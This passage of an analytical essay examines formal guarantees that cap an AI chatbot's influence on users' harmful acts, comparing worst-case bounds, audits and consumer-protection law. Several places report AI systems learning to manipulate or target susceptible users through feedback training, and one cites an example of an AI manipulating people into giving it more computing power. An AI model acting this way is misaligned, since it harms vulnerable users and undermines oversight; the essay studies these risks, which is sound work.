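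Unambiguous desirability permits some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all his possible selves agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career. In another, Charlie drinks less water than he wants to, and the system can make him drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. The test permits this too, although Carroll and colleagues are unsure whether it is acceptable. Requiring a person's possible selves to agree limits the outcomes a system may bring about, but it doesn't prevent the system from using fear to do so.

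The test covers only the possible selves of one person. If the same conspiracy theories drove Bob's neighbour to violence, the neighbour would have no say in whether the system showed them to Bob. Bob's selves also judge the system's behaviour, whereas a human model in H describes how someone responds to it. Finally, the test includes only selves that the system could produce, so it may become stricter as the system becomes more persuasive and has more selves to satisfy.

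Someone might object that not every self should have a veto. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, such as those from careful thought, from changes that an AI system should perhaps ignore. Ignoring tired Diana would allow the trainer to encourage her. Ignoring the conspiracy theorist would change nothing, because Bob as he is already rejects everything but inaction. Ignoring these selves gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but somebody must first decide which selves to ignore, and the formal model provides no way to do so.

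A system may also be unable to do nothing at all. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that every design makes some actions easier and others harder, and that even asking people about their preferences can change them. If they are right, inaction is itself a form of influence, which someone has chosen to treat as normal. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, but still find it a useful comparison in theory.

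### Whether the worst possible users could exist

A person who always does something harmful after reading about the Earth's axis is logically possible but implausible. How much that implausibility matters depends on the argument's other assumptions.

If a tutor always answers a question with the same words, one person who reacts to those words is enough to break the guarantee. If the tutor chooses among a million equally likely wordings, the effect on a person who reacts to only one of them is one in a million. The effect would exceed a cap of 1 per cent only for someone who reacts to more than 10,000 of the wordings and not to the baseline.

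Such a person is fairly easy to imagine when the baseline is silence, because every wording is an answer, and someone who believes that a machine is sending them secret instructions might take any answer as confirmation. When the baseline is a neutral answer, the wordings that the tutor uses more often may have nothing in common that a reader would notice. For example, the tutor might write "however" where the baseline has "but", and nobody would decide whether to resign based on that difference.

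Real people's reactions are also less than certain. Suppose that for each person in H, the probability of the harmful act differs by at most s between any two replies. The largest possible effect is then

s × TV(P, Q).

In the earlier example, the exhausted reader resigned with probability 0.05 after a neutral answer and 0.30 after the urgent message, so s must be at least 0.25 to include them. With s at 0.25 and a cap of 1 per cent, the distance can be at most 4 per cent. If the baseline is silence, a tutor could then answer four questions in a hundred instead of one. The guarantee still forbids almost everything, even though nobody in H reacts more strongly than the exhausted reader.

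The more doubtful assumption is that any reply could be the dangerous one. The exhausted reader responds to the urgent message because it is urgent and confirms what they already feel. Nothing known about people suggests that an explanation of the seasons would affect anyone in the same way. If H excluded people who react like this to harmless explanations, the tutor could answer freely, and the exhausted reader would be just as protected from urgent messages.

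Some people have triggers that outsiders can't predict. Someone with post-traumatic stress disorder may react strongly to an ordinary smell or place name because of its connection with the original event. But these reactions usually depend on what something means to the person. Any mention of the road where a car crash happened might upset a survivor, but one sentence about it is unlikely to upset them if another with the same meaning doesn't. Distress is also different from a specified harmful act such as resigning. Real triggers are therefore a reason to include some unusual people in H, but not people with every possible pattern of reactions.

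### Harm that nobody could foresee

Another objection is that, even if such people exist, a developer shouldn't have to protect them from harm that nobody could foresee. The formula for m doesn't include foresight. An unforeseeable reaction harms a person just as much as a foreseeable one, though most people would blame the developer less for it.

Complete ignorance about how people react is a weaker reason for silence than it seems. For every person h in H, there is a mirror-image person who does the harmful act with probability 1 − h(y) after each reply. Since P and Q both add up to 1,

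m(π, 1 − h) = −m(π, h).

For every possible user whom the tutor's answer would harm, there is another whom it would protect by the same amount. A developer with no evidence about which is more likely to exist would have no reason to expect silence to be safer. But a worst-case guarantee depends only on the user who would be harmed.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues along these lines in *Cluelessness* (2016). She thinks unforeseeable effects can cancel out in a decision when the possibilities are symmetrical in this way, but not when there are different, conflicting reasons to expect good and bad effects. A user who reacts to explanations of the Earth's axis seems to be the first kind of case. The exhausted reader isn't, because there is evidence that urgency makes things worse for exhausted people.

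One reply is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A developer who accepts this could prefer silence even when the possible harms and benefits are equally likely. Measuring m against silence builds in this preference, which is harder to defend for a service that people rely on for information about medicines. In the warning example, most people would hold a pharmacist responsible for saying nothing.

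It also matters whether a system exploits a reaction or merely sets it off. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) calls a situation *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily cause harm, and *unstable* if action that isn't aimed at the harm can easily cause it. The paper compares this distinction to the one between security and safety in computing. Making someone type "Delete my_repo" before deleting their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while requiring a secret password helps against both.

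The tutor that sets off a reaction by explaining the seasons is an example of instability. Removing its incentive to exploit people would not help, because it has no plan to exploit them. The paper treats proving stability as an open problem, since one bad outcome can show that a situation is unstable, but there is no similar way to show stability. If H contains every possible response, proving stability is hopeless, because for any departure from the baseline, H contains someone who reacts badly to it.

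A developer should still be careful about calling a reaction unforeseeable. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to target users whose favourite colour was red. Training can find patterns that people miss if those patterns affect the feedback the system learns from. A strange reaction could therefore become a target if many users share it and it leads them to reward the system. If a reaction occurs in only one person and doesn't affect the feedback, the system can only set it off by accident.

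### An empty guarantee or too large a set of users

The total variation distance depends only on what the chatbot and the baseline write. So when H contains every possible response, a guarantee about effects on people becomes a rule that the chatbot must write almost exactly what the baseline would. This rule might be useful if the baseline were a chatbot that people already had good reason to trust, but it would prevent the new chatbot from being much better.

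Machine learning has a similar result. The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, show that all methods of learning from examples perform equally well on new cases when their performance is averaged over every possible pattern in the data. Researchers concluded that learning requires assumptions about which patterns occur, not that it is impossible. Engineers who prove that an aircraft will stay stable in the wind likewise assume a limit on how hard the wind can blow.

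A worst-case guarantee over a smaller H can leave room for useful work. *Human Control* (2023) gives an example in which a person wants one of three things, and a system can either leave them alone or manipulate them. Manipulation distorts what they ask for, and the system is uncertain which of two human models describes the distortion. One existing method chooses its policy according to the probability it assigns to each model, and can do harm as a result. A system that never manipulates the person and does what they ask performs well under both models, with an expected score of two thirds, compared with zero if it is shut down. It doesn't need a model of the distortion because it acts only on undistorted requests.

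The impossibility result for the tutor is therefore an objection to an H with no limits, not to worst-case guarantees in general. A developer can stop imaginary users from blocking harmless answers by limiting H to real people, but real people with conflicting needs will still limit how low the cap can be. The two patients in the warning example are realistic, and no policy that treats them alike can bring both their risks below about 20 per cent. In Bob's case, two possible selves are enough to rule out everything but inaction.

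Each limit on H also needs evidence that the people it excludes don't exist. Few would object to excluding someone who resigns after reading "however" but not after reading "but". Excluding a person with mania who treats mild encouragement as an order is harder to justify, because the trials that might show how common such reactions are don't admit people with mania.

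## Limiting the worst case so that useful influence remains permitted

A developer has four ways to stop a worst-case guarantee from forbidding almost everything: limit how strongly the people in H can react, choose a better baseline, cap the ratio between two risks instead of their difference, or look for behaviour that is safe for a few realistic but conflicting kinds of people. Each permits more influence than a guarantee for every conceivable user, but leaves some people unprotected.

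### A limit on susceptibility

A developer could include in H only people whose *odds* of doing the harmful act rise by no more than a certain factor, whatever the chatbot writes. The odds are the probability that someone does the act divided by the probability that they don't, so a 1 per cent risk means odds of 1 to 99. If the chatbot can multiply the odds by at most K, a person whose risk is p after the baseline has a risk of at most

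Kp / (1 − p + Kp)

after talking to the chatbot.

| Risk after the baseline | Highest risk if the odds can triple | Highest risk if the odds can rise eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 29.6% |
| 30% | 56.3% | 77.4% |

To guarantee that the risk for someone who starts at 1 per cent rises by less than 2 percentage points, the developer has to assume that nobody's odds can more than roughly triple. Under the same assumption, the risk for someone who starts at 30 per cent could rise by 26 points. A 2-point cap holds at every starting risk only if nobody's odds can rise by more than about 8 per cent. The assumption also has to cover the whole conversation, because if each message can raise the odds by a tenth, twelve messages can more than triple them.

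A trial can't establish the limit, because the same average can come from a small rise in everyone's odds or a very large rise for a few people. Even if everyone's odds rise by the same factor, the odds ratio for the whole group is lower than that factor when people start from different risks. If half the users start at 1 per cent and half at 50 per cent, and the chatbot multiplies everyone's odds by eight, the overall rate rises from 25.5 to 48.2 per cent, an odds ratio of only 2.7. The odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues found for investment advice are therefore not upper limits for individual investors. Cen and Shah designed their audit of social media to test one pair of inputs at a time partly because a good average can hide bad outcomes for a minority.

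The people outside the limit may be those who most need protection. In the earlier example, the urgent message raised the exhausted reader's risk of resigning from 5 to 30 per cent, which is slightly more than an eightfold rise in the odds. A limit of eight would exclude this reader, and someone with mania could be much further outside it.

A single limit for all messages can also make the guarantee either empty or too strict. If no message can more than triple anyone's odds, and everyone starts at 1 per cent, then every chatbot meets a 2-point cap, including one that sends everyone the urgent message. The guarantee then restricts nothing, because all the safety comes from the assumption about people. If any reply could instead raise the odds eightfold, the chatbot again has to stay close to the baseline, even when it explains the seasons.

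The limit therefore has to depend on the kind of message. A developer might assume that pressure can multiply the odds by at most 8 and plain information by at most 1.5. A user who starts at 1 per cent could then reach 7.5 per cent after pressure but only 1.5 per cent after information, so a chatbot that only informs would meet the 2-point cap. A chatbot that uses pressure a quarter of the time would also meet it, unless the developer bans pressure outright. This is the most useful form of the assumption, but it requires evidence about how the most susceptible people respond to each kind of message and, as an output rule does, a way to tell information from pressure.

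### An audit without human models

Cen and Shah's audit compares the feeds a platform would show to two invented users, and it needs no limit on susceptibility. It treats each feed as random draws from a distribution with unknown parameters, estimates the parameters of both feeds, and fails the platform if the estimates are too far apart.

In the simplest version, each post gets one score, for example for how strongly it supports vaccination. If the two feeds have average scores a and b, each contains n posts, and the posts' scores have a standard deviation of σ, the platform fails when

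(a − b)² / σ² ≥ (2 / n) × 3.84.

The number 3.84 sets the false alarm rate at 5 per cent. With 100 posts and σ equal to 1, the platform fails if the averages differ by about 0.28 or more. The general version handles several parameters and replaces 1/σ² with the Fisher information, which measures how much information a feed contains about its parameters.

The guarantee that no one's decisions will reveal which feed they saw applies to every user, because the invented profile can affect a person's decisions only through the feed. A guarantee based on total variation distance rests on the same reasoning, but the audit is much less strict about wording. Two feeds with entirely different posts can pass the audit if their estimated parameters are close.

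Passing the audit also guarantees less than a cap on the effect m would. If the true averages of the two feeds differ by exactly 0.28, the platform passes about half the time. Yet a person who refuses a vaccine whenever their feed's average score falls below the midpoint between the two true averages would refuse with a probability of about 92 per cent after one feed and 8 per cent after the other. Longer feeds don't solve the problem, because the difference that the audit tolerates shrinks at the same rate as the random variation in the feeds. An auditor could detect the difference by pooling many feeds for the same invented users, but that would be a stricter test than the published one, which is designed to avoid wrongly accusing platforms.

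The theorem also assumes that the posts in a feed are independent draws from the same distribution, which has to belong to a standard family that includes the bell curve. The false-alarm rate holds only as feeds become infinitely long, and the test is provably the best of its kind only when there is a single parameter. A chatbot's messages are not independent draws, since each one responds to what the user has just written.

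### The "most gullible user"

Cen and Shah also interpret the audit psychologically. They estimate the parameters with the *minimum-variance unbiased estimator*, which has the lowest variance of all estimators that are right on average. In the vaccination example, this is the average score. They imagine a person who forms beliefs in the same way, the "most gullible user", who "hangs on every word". Someone who supports vaccination whatever they read is biased in the statistical sense, and someone who skims headlines or distrusts the platform forms more variable beliefs. Both respond less to the feed than the imagined user.

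However, this user is a perfect statistician who takes the feed at face value. Someone who reads a slightly negative feed and concludes that vaccines kill most children is also biased, but responds more strongly than this user would. The proof behind the psychological reading shows that, under certain conditions, the best test of which option a feed favours uses this user's estimator, but it doesn't show that nobody overreacts. The audit doesn't depend on this reading, because it compares the feeds themselves, and that comparison covers people who overreact.

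In practice, the audit leaves out people who react to something its statistical model doesn't include. For example, two feeds might have the same average score even though only one contains photographs of dying children. Cen and Shah suggest making the model just rich enough to reflect common ways of thinking. That keeps the calculation manageable, but it reintroduces an assumption about people and may exclude someone in a psychotic episode.

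A platform can also pass by adding variety to its feeds. If σ rises from 1 to 3, the permitted difference between the averages rises from 0.28 to 0.83. Cen and Shah welcome this, because a platform that wants to keep a profitable difference between two feeds has a reason to include opposing views in both. The extra variety may help a reader who weighs all the posts, but not one who remembers only the most frightening ones.

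Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, object to designing an audit around the most gullible user. They argue that this user may be unrealistically gullible and cause constant false alarms, and that nobody could change their views gradually if a platform failed the audit whenever that user's views shifted slightly. They also worry that people could fool the auditor by creating fake accounts that behave even more gullibly. This last worry seems mistaken, because the gullible user in Cen and Shah's audit is a formula applied to the feed, not one of the platform's users.

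Huleihel and Refael instead average the platform's influence over many users. They also follow the feeds over time, so that a platform can't behave well only on the day of the test. Following feeds over time is a clear improvement and suits conversations better. But averaging can again hide harm to a minority, the problem Cen and Shah wanted to avoid.

### Baselines that users consent to

An auditor needs a baseline to test whether a platform pushes both invented users too far. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes using the feed that a user has agreed to see. On Twitter, this could be posts from accounts the user follows, in chronological order. The platform can add advertisements and suggested posts, but an audit similar to Cen and Shah's checks that the resulting feed would lead to similar decisions to the baseline.

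This baseline differs from person to person, so nobody has to decide which content is acceptable for everyone. It also permits a lot of influence, because a user can choose to follow a fitness coach who shouts at them. But Cen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who enjoys conspiracy theories will have them in the baseline, and the platform can keep showing them. Such a person is protected only from what the platform adds. If the exhausted reader follows ten accounts that urge people to quit their jobs, a feed full of such advice passes.

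Chatbots have no obvious equivalent of a timeline, but the closest may be what the user has asked for, such as daily reminders to exercise. A developer could use as the baseline a chatbot that sends the agreed reminders, and cap any effect beyond that. For most people, this seems a better baseline than a chatbot that sends nothing. It works badly for someone who asks a chatbot to make all their decisions, because their consent may result from the dependence that the guarantee should prevent.

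### A cap on the ratio of risks

Research on privacy faced a similar problem. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that a formal version of this goal is impossible. The abstract of a later paper, *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, states the condition more fully, limiting the impossibility to useful databases. A database that never answers a question reveals nothing, just as a silent chatbot has no effect when the baseline is silence.

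The obstacle to Dalenius's goal is what people already know. In the standard example, a database gives the average height of women from each country, and someone knows that a particular woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The database then reveals her height to that person, even if she isn't in it. Ken (2015), in *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea*, notes that the goal might be achievable in a closed system, where people have no information except the database's answers. Chatbot users similarly bring their own beliefs, so an explanation of the seasons that is harmless to most people can harm someone who thinks that astronomical facts are coded orders.

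Dwork replaced the absolute goal with a relative one called *differential privacy*, which limits how much including a person's data can raise their risk. If two databases differ in only one person's data, any result must be at most e^ε times as likely from one as from the other, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. The woman's height still becomes known, but this would have happened without her data too.

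The effect m is already relative to a baseline, so comparison alone doesn't solve the problem for chatbots. Capping a ratio instead of a difference does help. If the chatbot's probability P(y) of giving each reply y is at most R times the baseline's probability Q(y), then for every person h,

P(harmful act | π, h) = the sum of P(y) × h(y) ≤ R × the sum of Q(y) × h(y) = R × P(harmful act | π0, h).

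If R is 3, nobody's risk can more than triple, so a person who starts at 1 per cent stays at or below 3 per cent. This holds for every conceivable user and requires no human model. It also permits far more influence than a cap on the difference. A 2-point cap over the full H keeps the total variation distance at or below 2 per cent, whereas a ratio cap of 3 allows it to reach two thirds.

A limit on the ratio protects people least when they are already in danger. If the limit is three, someone whose risk is 30 per cent after the baseline could reach 90 per cent after talking to the chatbot. The limit also applies to helpful effects, so if 10 per cent of people call a helpline after the baseline, at most 30 per cent would do so after talking to the chatbot. Ratios multiply over a conversation, as the odds do, so the developer has to divide the allowance among the messages. Designers of private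 databases also divide up ε, which they call a privacy budget.

The chatbot also can't write anything that the baseline would never write. It still can't answer a question if the baseline is silence, or add a comma that the baseline always leaves out. A developer could treat replies with the same meaning as one reply, but the guarantee would then cover only people who respond to meaning and not to punctuation.

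The analogy with privacy also fails in a more basic way. One person's data barely changes an average over thousands of people, so a database can be useful to researchers while almost hiding each participant. Advice is useful because it changes what one person does, and that effect can't be hidden by averaging over other people. A database also has a natural baseline, the same database without that person, whereas somebody has to choose the baseline for a chatbot.

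Differential privacy resembles a limit on how much a chatbot's replies depend on one fact about a user. Cen and Shah note a parallel between differential privacy and their comparison of two inputs, though the techniques differ. For example, a developer could require that mentioning three sleepless nights makes no reply more than three times as likely, or less than a third as likely. This would restrain a chatbot that targets exhausted people, but also one that would tell only exhausted people to postpone big decisions.

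### Safe behaviour under conflicting human models

Another approach is to give up on covering everyone and look for behaviour that works for several plausible kinds of people, even when those people react in opposite ways. *Human Control* illustrates this with the system that can manipulate a person before choosing one of three options for them.

The person wants one of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Under one human model, a manipulated person who wants 0 asks for 1, one who wants 1 asks for 2, and one who wants 2 asks for 0. Under the other, the shift goes the opposite way. (The paper's text describes the second person as unaffected by manipulation, but the best policy it gives for this person fits an opposite shift.) A system that assumes the first model is correct manipulates the person and, when the person asks for 1, chooses 0. It scores more than two thirds if that model is correct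 and minus two thirds if the other one is. A system that doesn't manipulate the person scores two thirds under either model, giving up some possible gain to avoid a serious loss.

The paper also gives three conditions under which an AI system is never worse for a person, on average, than a neutral outcome:

- The system always stops when the person asks it to.
- The person is *vigilant*, meaning that they ask it to stop whenever continuing would be worse for them than stopping, given what they know.
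- Stopping is no worse on average than the neutral outcome.

A vigilant person asks the system to stop whenever continuing would be worse, and it does, so if they don't ask, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The paper also proves that a system meeting the first two conditions does at least as well as stopping even if the person's values and behaviour change, as long as the person remains vigilant.

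This guarantee permits a great deal of influence, because the system can advise, argue and encourage until someone tells it to stop. But it doesn't protect people who aren't vigilant. An exhausted user may not realise that the conversation is harming them, and someone whose delusions a chatbot confirms may want it to continue. The paper treats the guarantee as depending on both the system and the particular person, so it may not hold for the same person after three sleepless nights.

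Some manipulation also remains possible. A system could influence a person's mood or preferences if its benefits were large enough that the person would still be right to let it continue. In the paper's example, an AI system cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A chatbot that gives excellent medical advice but makes the user dependent on the chatbot could meet all three conditions.

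To check them directly, a developer would have to know what is really good for the person, and would then have less need of the person's instructions. The paper suggests partial substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the user, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. It leaves open how close these come to making people vigilant, and they would probably help least when someone is too tired or ill to follow a debate.

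### The reluctant patient

The four approaches lead to different results when influence is clearly useful. A man who takes a blood thinner tells an AI health adviser that there is blood in his urine but he doesn't want to see a doctor. In this invented example, 20 per cent of such users see a doctor after a neutral answer that lists possible causes, and 50 per cent do so after the adviser urges them to go. But a frightened patient may stop taking the pills, which could cause a stroke. After the neutral answer, 1 per cent stop. The developer wants urging to raise that figure by no more than 2 percentage points.

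| Approach | When the adviser may urge him | Who remains at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on susceptibility | If urging can't raise anyone's odds of stopping the pills more than about threefold | Very anxious patients, whose odds could rise further |
| Better baseline | If the baseline also urges patients to go, or he has agreed to such advice | Patients whom the baseline itself frightens, and those who refuse the advice out of fear |
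| Ratio of at most 3 | Up to three times as often as the baseline does | Patients who were already likely to stop the pills |
| Conflicting human models | Until he asks it to stop | Patients who are too frightened or ill to judge when it should stop |

The choice of baseline makes the most difference. If the baseline is a neutral answer that never urges anyone to see a doctor, the ratio cap rules out urging altogether. If the baseline urges three patients in ten, the adviser may urge nine in ten. If the developer chooses what a nurse on a telephone helpline would say, urging may not depart from the baseline at all. The patient who panics and stops taking his pills is then just as badly off, but none of the harm is attributed to the adviser under the guarantee.

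Following instructions has the opposite weakness. The man has already said he doesn't want to see a doctor. If he now asks the adviser to drop the subject, it must, even though he may have bladder cancer. This approach works best when people know what they want and can say so. The other three approaches can permit the adviser to keep urging him, which is what many doctors would do.

Conflicting models of how people react are more helpful for choosing the wording. An alarming message may send one patient to a doctor and lead another to throw away his pills. "Please see a doctor today, and don't stop your pills before you have spoken to one" gives both patients a reason to go and warns the second against stopping his pills. A developer who also assumed that this message could at most triple anyone's odds of stopping the pills could meet the 2-point cap and still let the adviser send it.

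That assumption would still exclude the most anxious patients. A separate tail guarantee, which caps the average effect on the worst-affected 5 per cent, would at least include them. To check either one, the developer would need to know how very anxious patients respond to this message compared with an answer that only lists the possible causes.

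## How law has chosen whom to protect

Long before chatbots, judges and regulators had to decide how much weight to give the most susceptible people in disputes over face cream, swimming aids, eggs and polluted air. They seldom knew how those people would react. American advertising law at first protected almost everybody but later gave up much of that protection, for reasons that also apply to chatbots.

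### From the credulous to the reasonable consumer

The leading early case is the Second Circuit's *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, had ordered a company to stop calling a make-up base "Rejuvenescence Cream". The company's advertisements promised the texture of youth, but it argued that no clear-thinking person could believe this, so nobody could be deceived. The appeals court answered that the law protects the public, "that vast multitude which includes the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous".

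The judges reasoned that a false claim can deceive inexperienced people even when experts see through it. The FTC had to show only that the claim could deceive, not that it had deceived any customer. The court also left it to the FTC to weigh the chance of deception against the inconvenience to a merchant of changing a name or package. That inconvenience is easy to dismiss when the claim is false, since an honest seller loses nothing. The FTC could probably have won under a much less protective standard, because a dermatologist had testified that the *average* woman might expect the cream to restore her youth.

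Judges in this period worried about frightened people as well as ignorant ones. The Third Circuit's *Belmont Laboratories v. Federal Trade Commission* (1939) quotes a journalist who said that the makers of patent medicines described the symptoms of diseases in ways that terrorised their readers.

The FTC (1963) limited this protection when it ruled that a claim is not deceptive merely because "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience misunderstands it unreasonably. The case was against Heinz Kirchner, who advertised an inflatable swimming aid called Swim-Ezy as "invisible" under a bathing suit. The device was a rubber bladder, so anyone who took the word literally was misled. The FTC dismissed this part of the complaint because most buyers would understand only that other swimmers wouldn't notice the device. It added that some people may believe all Danish pastry comes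 from Denmark, but a baker elsewhere can still sell it under that name.

This is close to the argument that a guarantee for every conceivable user permits only silence, since somebody could misread even an honest claim. The FTC repeated that its duty extended to gullible people, and objected only to pushing the principle "to an absurd extreme". As an exception, it would judge advertising aimed at an especially susceptible group, such as children, by its effect on that group.

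Kirchner's advertisements also claimed that the device made anyone unsinkable, and the FTC was much stricter about this claim. The Ninth Circuit rejected his appeal in *Heinz W. Kirchner v. Federal Trade Commission* (1964), holding that even if most users would float, he could not tell all of them that they would, because "the consequences to the sinkable users might be tragic". The warning had to appear in the advertisement rather than in the package, where buyers might not read it and would in any case see it only after paying.

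Both claims were about the same device and reached the same buyers, but a buyer who believed "unsinkable" could drown, while one who misunderstood "invisible" risked embarrassment. The share of people a seller is allowed to mislead therefore depends on how serious the harm to them would be. For a guarantee on chatbots, this would mean lowering the cap τ as the specified harm becomes more serious.

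The FTC set out its policy on deception in a 1983 letter to a congressional committee. It treats a practice as deceptive if the practice is likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances" and to affect what that consumer chooses or does (FTC, 1983). The letter repeats the passage about Danish pastry and lists greater certainty about enforcement among its aims. Two commissioners dissented.

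Under the FTC's statement, an interpretation can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and a practice that misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is deceptive. The statement doesn't say what percentage counts as a significant minority. The standard resembles a quantile guarantee for a chatbot with an unstated δ, except that the FTC first excludes everyone whose reaction it considers unreasonable.

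When a company aims its marketing at a particular audience, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that audience would react. Its example is a cure marketed to terminally ill people, who may be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims. The same rule protects doctors less, because the FTC judges a drug advertisement aimed at them in light of what they know.

The statement is inconsistent about when this rule applies. Its summary covers practices that affect a group *or* are directed primarily at it, but its longer discussion covers only practices that target a group. The difference matters for a chatbot that sends everyone the urgent message about resigning, because the message affects exhausted people more than others but doesn't target them. If the chatbot had learned to send it only to them, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out gameable users, exhausted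 people would arguably be a targeted audience even though nobody at the company had chosen them.

Deception law also barely applies to that message, because the message contains pressure and almost no factual claims. The FTC can instead call a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the practice's benefits don't outweigh that injury. The exhausted reader might have a stronger case than the engineer that the injury wasn't reasonably avoidable. But weighing injuries against benefits brings back the problem with averages, since good advice to many people could outweigh serious harm to a few.

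### The average consumer in Europe

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, developed its standard in a case about eggs. A German company, Gut Springenheide, sold them as "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs", although the six cereals made up only 60 per cent of the hens' feed. German courts found the label could mislead a significant proportion of buyers into thinking the hens ate only those cereals. On appeal, Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked the European Court whether judges should find out what consumers actually expect or apply a legal concept of the consumer. It also asked whether the informed or the casual shopper counts, and what percentage of people must be misled.

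The European Court of Justice (1998) ruled that judges should ask what an average consumer, someone "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", would presumably expect. Judges may order a survey when a case is particularly difficult. If they do, national law determines how many people must be misled to justify a ban.

The average-consumer standard is weaker than an average guarantee. An average guarantee averages the effects on everybody, including the most susceptible, whereas the average consumer is a single human model h that a judge imagines. Policy A in the earlier example, which does most of its harm to a susceptible 2 per cent of users, has an average effect of 0.498 percentage points but an effect of only 0.1 on a typical user. A judge who imagines a typical user would consider only the 0.1 effect and leave out the harm to susceptible users.

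Trade is the main reason for the European standard. EU law restricts national rules that keep out goods from other member states, and rules that protect a country's most careless shoppers can keep out many goods. In a 1995 case about Mars ice-cream bars, a German association objected to wrappers whose "+10%" marking covered more than a tenth of the surface. The company's side argued before the European Court of Justice that a ban was disproportionate and that consumers were not so gullible. The judges agreed that reasonably careful consumers know that a marking's size needn't match the size of the increase.

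*Consumer information in the case law of the European Court of Justice*, written from a German point of view, welcomes this approach. It criticizes German courts for portraying the consumer as a "helpless, debilitated, immature creature", unlike real Germans. Even if most shoppers are more capable than that, some may still be helpless.

In a later cosmetics case, German law was said to forbid a firming cream with "lifting" in its name, because buyers might expect lasting effects like those of surgery. The European Court of Justice allowed such a ban only if the name misled the average consumer. It doubted at first sight that such a consumer would expect lasting results, but left the question to the German court. In the American case over Rejuvenescence Cream, the company had argued unsuccessfully that sensible people wouldn't believe its claim, but in Europe that argument had become a good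 defence.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) adopted the average consumer as its benchmark and added two rules for groups. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, courts consider the average member of that group. Article 5(3) goes further and covers some groups that the trader didn't aim at. It applies when

- a practice is likely to distort the economic behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group,
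- the group is particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and
- the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this.

Credulous people therefore regained some protection, but only as a group that a trader can identify and foresee. The law also assesses the effect on the group's average member. If a chatbot badly affects one in twenty people with depression and hardly affects the others, the average member may be fine.

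In its guidance on the directive, revised in 2021, the European Commission suggests that courts could even judge a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the one person it was personalised for. This fits chatbots well, since they write each reply for one reader. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and it's unclear what "average consumer" means when the group has only one member.

### Cognitive bias in *Compass Banca*

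Psychologists have long objected that even attentive people make predictable mistakes. The objection came before the European Court of Justice in a case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender that offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Italy's competition authority considered this an aggressive practice and wanted customers to have time to think between signing the two contracts. An Italian court asked the European court whether the average consumer is perfectly rational or has the usual human limitations.

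The Italian court asked about "framing". The commentary *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) points out that the word normally refers to a cognitive bias, not a commercial practice. People affected by it choose differently depending on how someone presents the same options. A borrower who sees the loan and the insurance side by side may think the loan requires the insurance.

The European Court of Justice (2024) accepted that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, even when well informed. But the risk of a bias is not enough to make a practice unfair. RDMF's *Sinopsis 9 de diciembre* (2024), a Spanish legal digest, highlights the judges' condition that someone must prove the practice can, in the particular circumstances, substantially alter the behaviour of a reasonably attentive person. According to the summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), offering a loan and insurance together is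 therefore not always unfair, even without a pause and even if it is likely to create a framing bias. An authority that has established that a trader's practice is unfair may require a pause, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the ruling "a cautious update" of the benchmark. The caution lies mostly in the burden of proof. Suppose 30 per cent of borrowers buy the insurance when they see both offers together and 28 per cent after a week's pause. The difference may be real, but a judge could easily find it too small to matter. Yet that 2-point difference could come from a few borrowers who can't resist the joint offer. A study of average behaviour wouldn't reveal them, and the legal test doesn't require anyone to look for them.

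The ruling makes EU consumer law's model of the average consumer more realistic without extending it to more people. An engineer who is swayed by a well-known bias now fits the model, but someone who reacts far more strongly than the engineer still has to belong to a vulnerable group to be protected.

### Manipulation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) deals with manipulation directly. Its first bans took effect in February 2025, and companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

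Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions are met. The techniques must aim to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to somebody. The second condition resembles the comparison with a baseline in the effect m, though the Act doesn't specify what the person would have encountered instead.

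Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", whatever technique they use. The ban applies if the exploitation materially distorts behaviour, or is meant to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed only age and physical or mental disability, and covered only physical and psychological harm. Legislators later added social and economic situations and removed the limit on the type of harm.

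Neither ban mentions an average consumer. Both refer to a person as well as a group, so an authority could in principle act on harm to a single user. This makes the Act closer to a worst-case standard than consumer law is. However, the Act covers fewer outcomes, because it requires significant harm, whereas consumer law requires only a distorted purchase.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines on these bans (2025) explain what counts as significant harm. Authorities should consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small harms can also add up to a significant one. The bans can apply even if a company did not intend to manipulate or harm anyone, and the guidelines note that a system may learn to manipulate people because training on human feedback rewards it.

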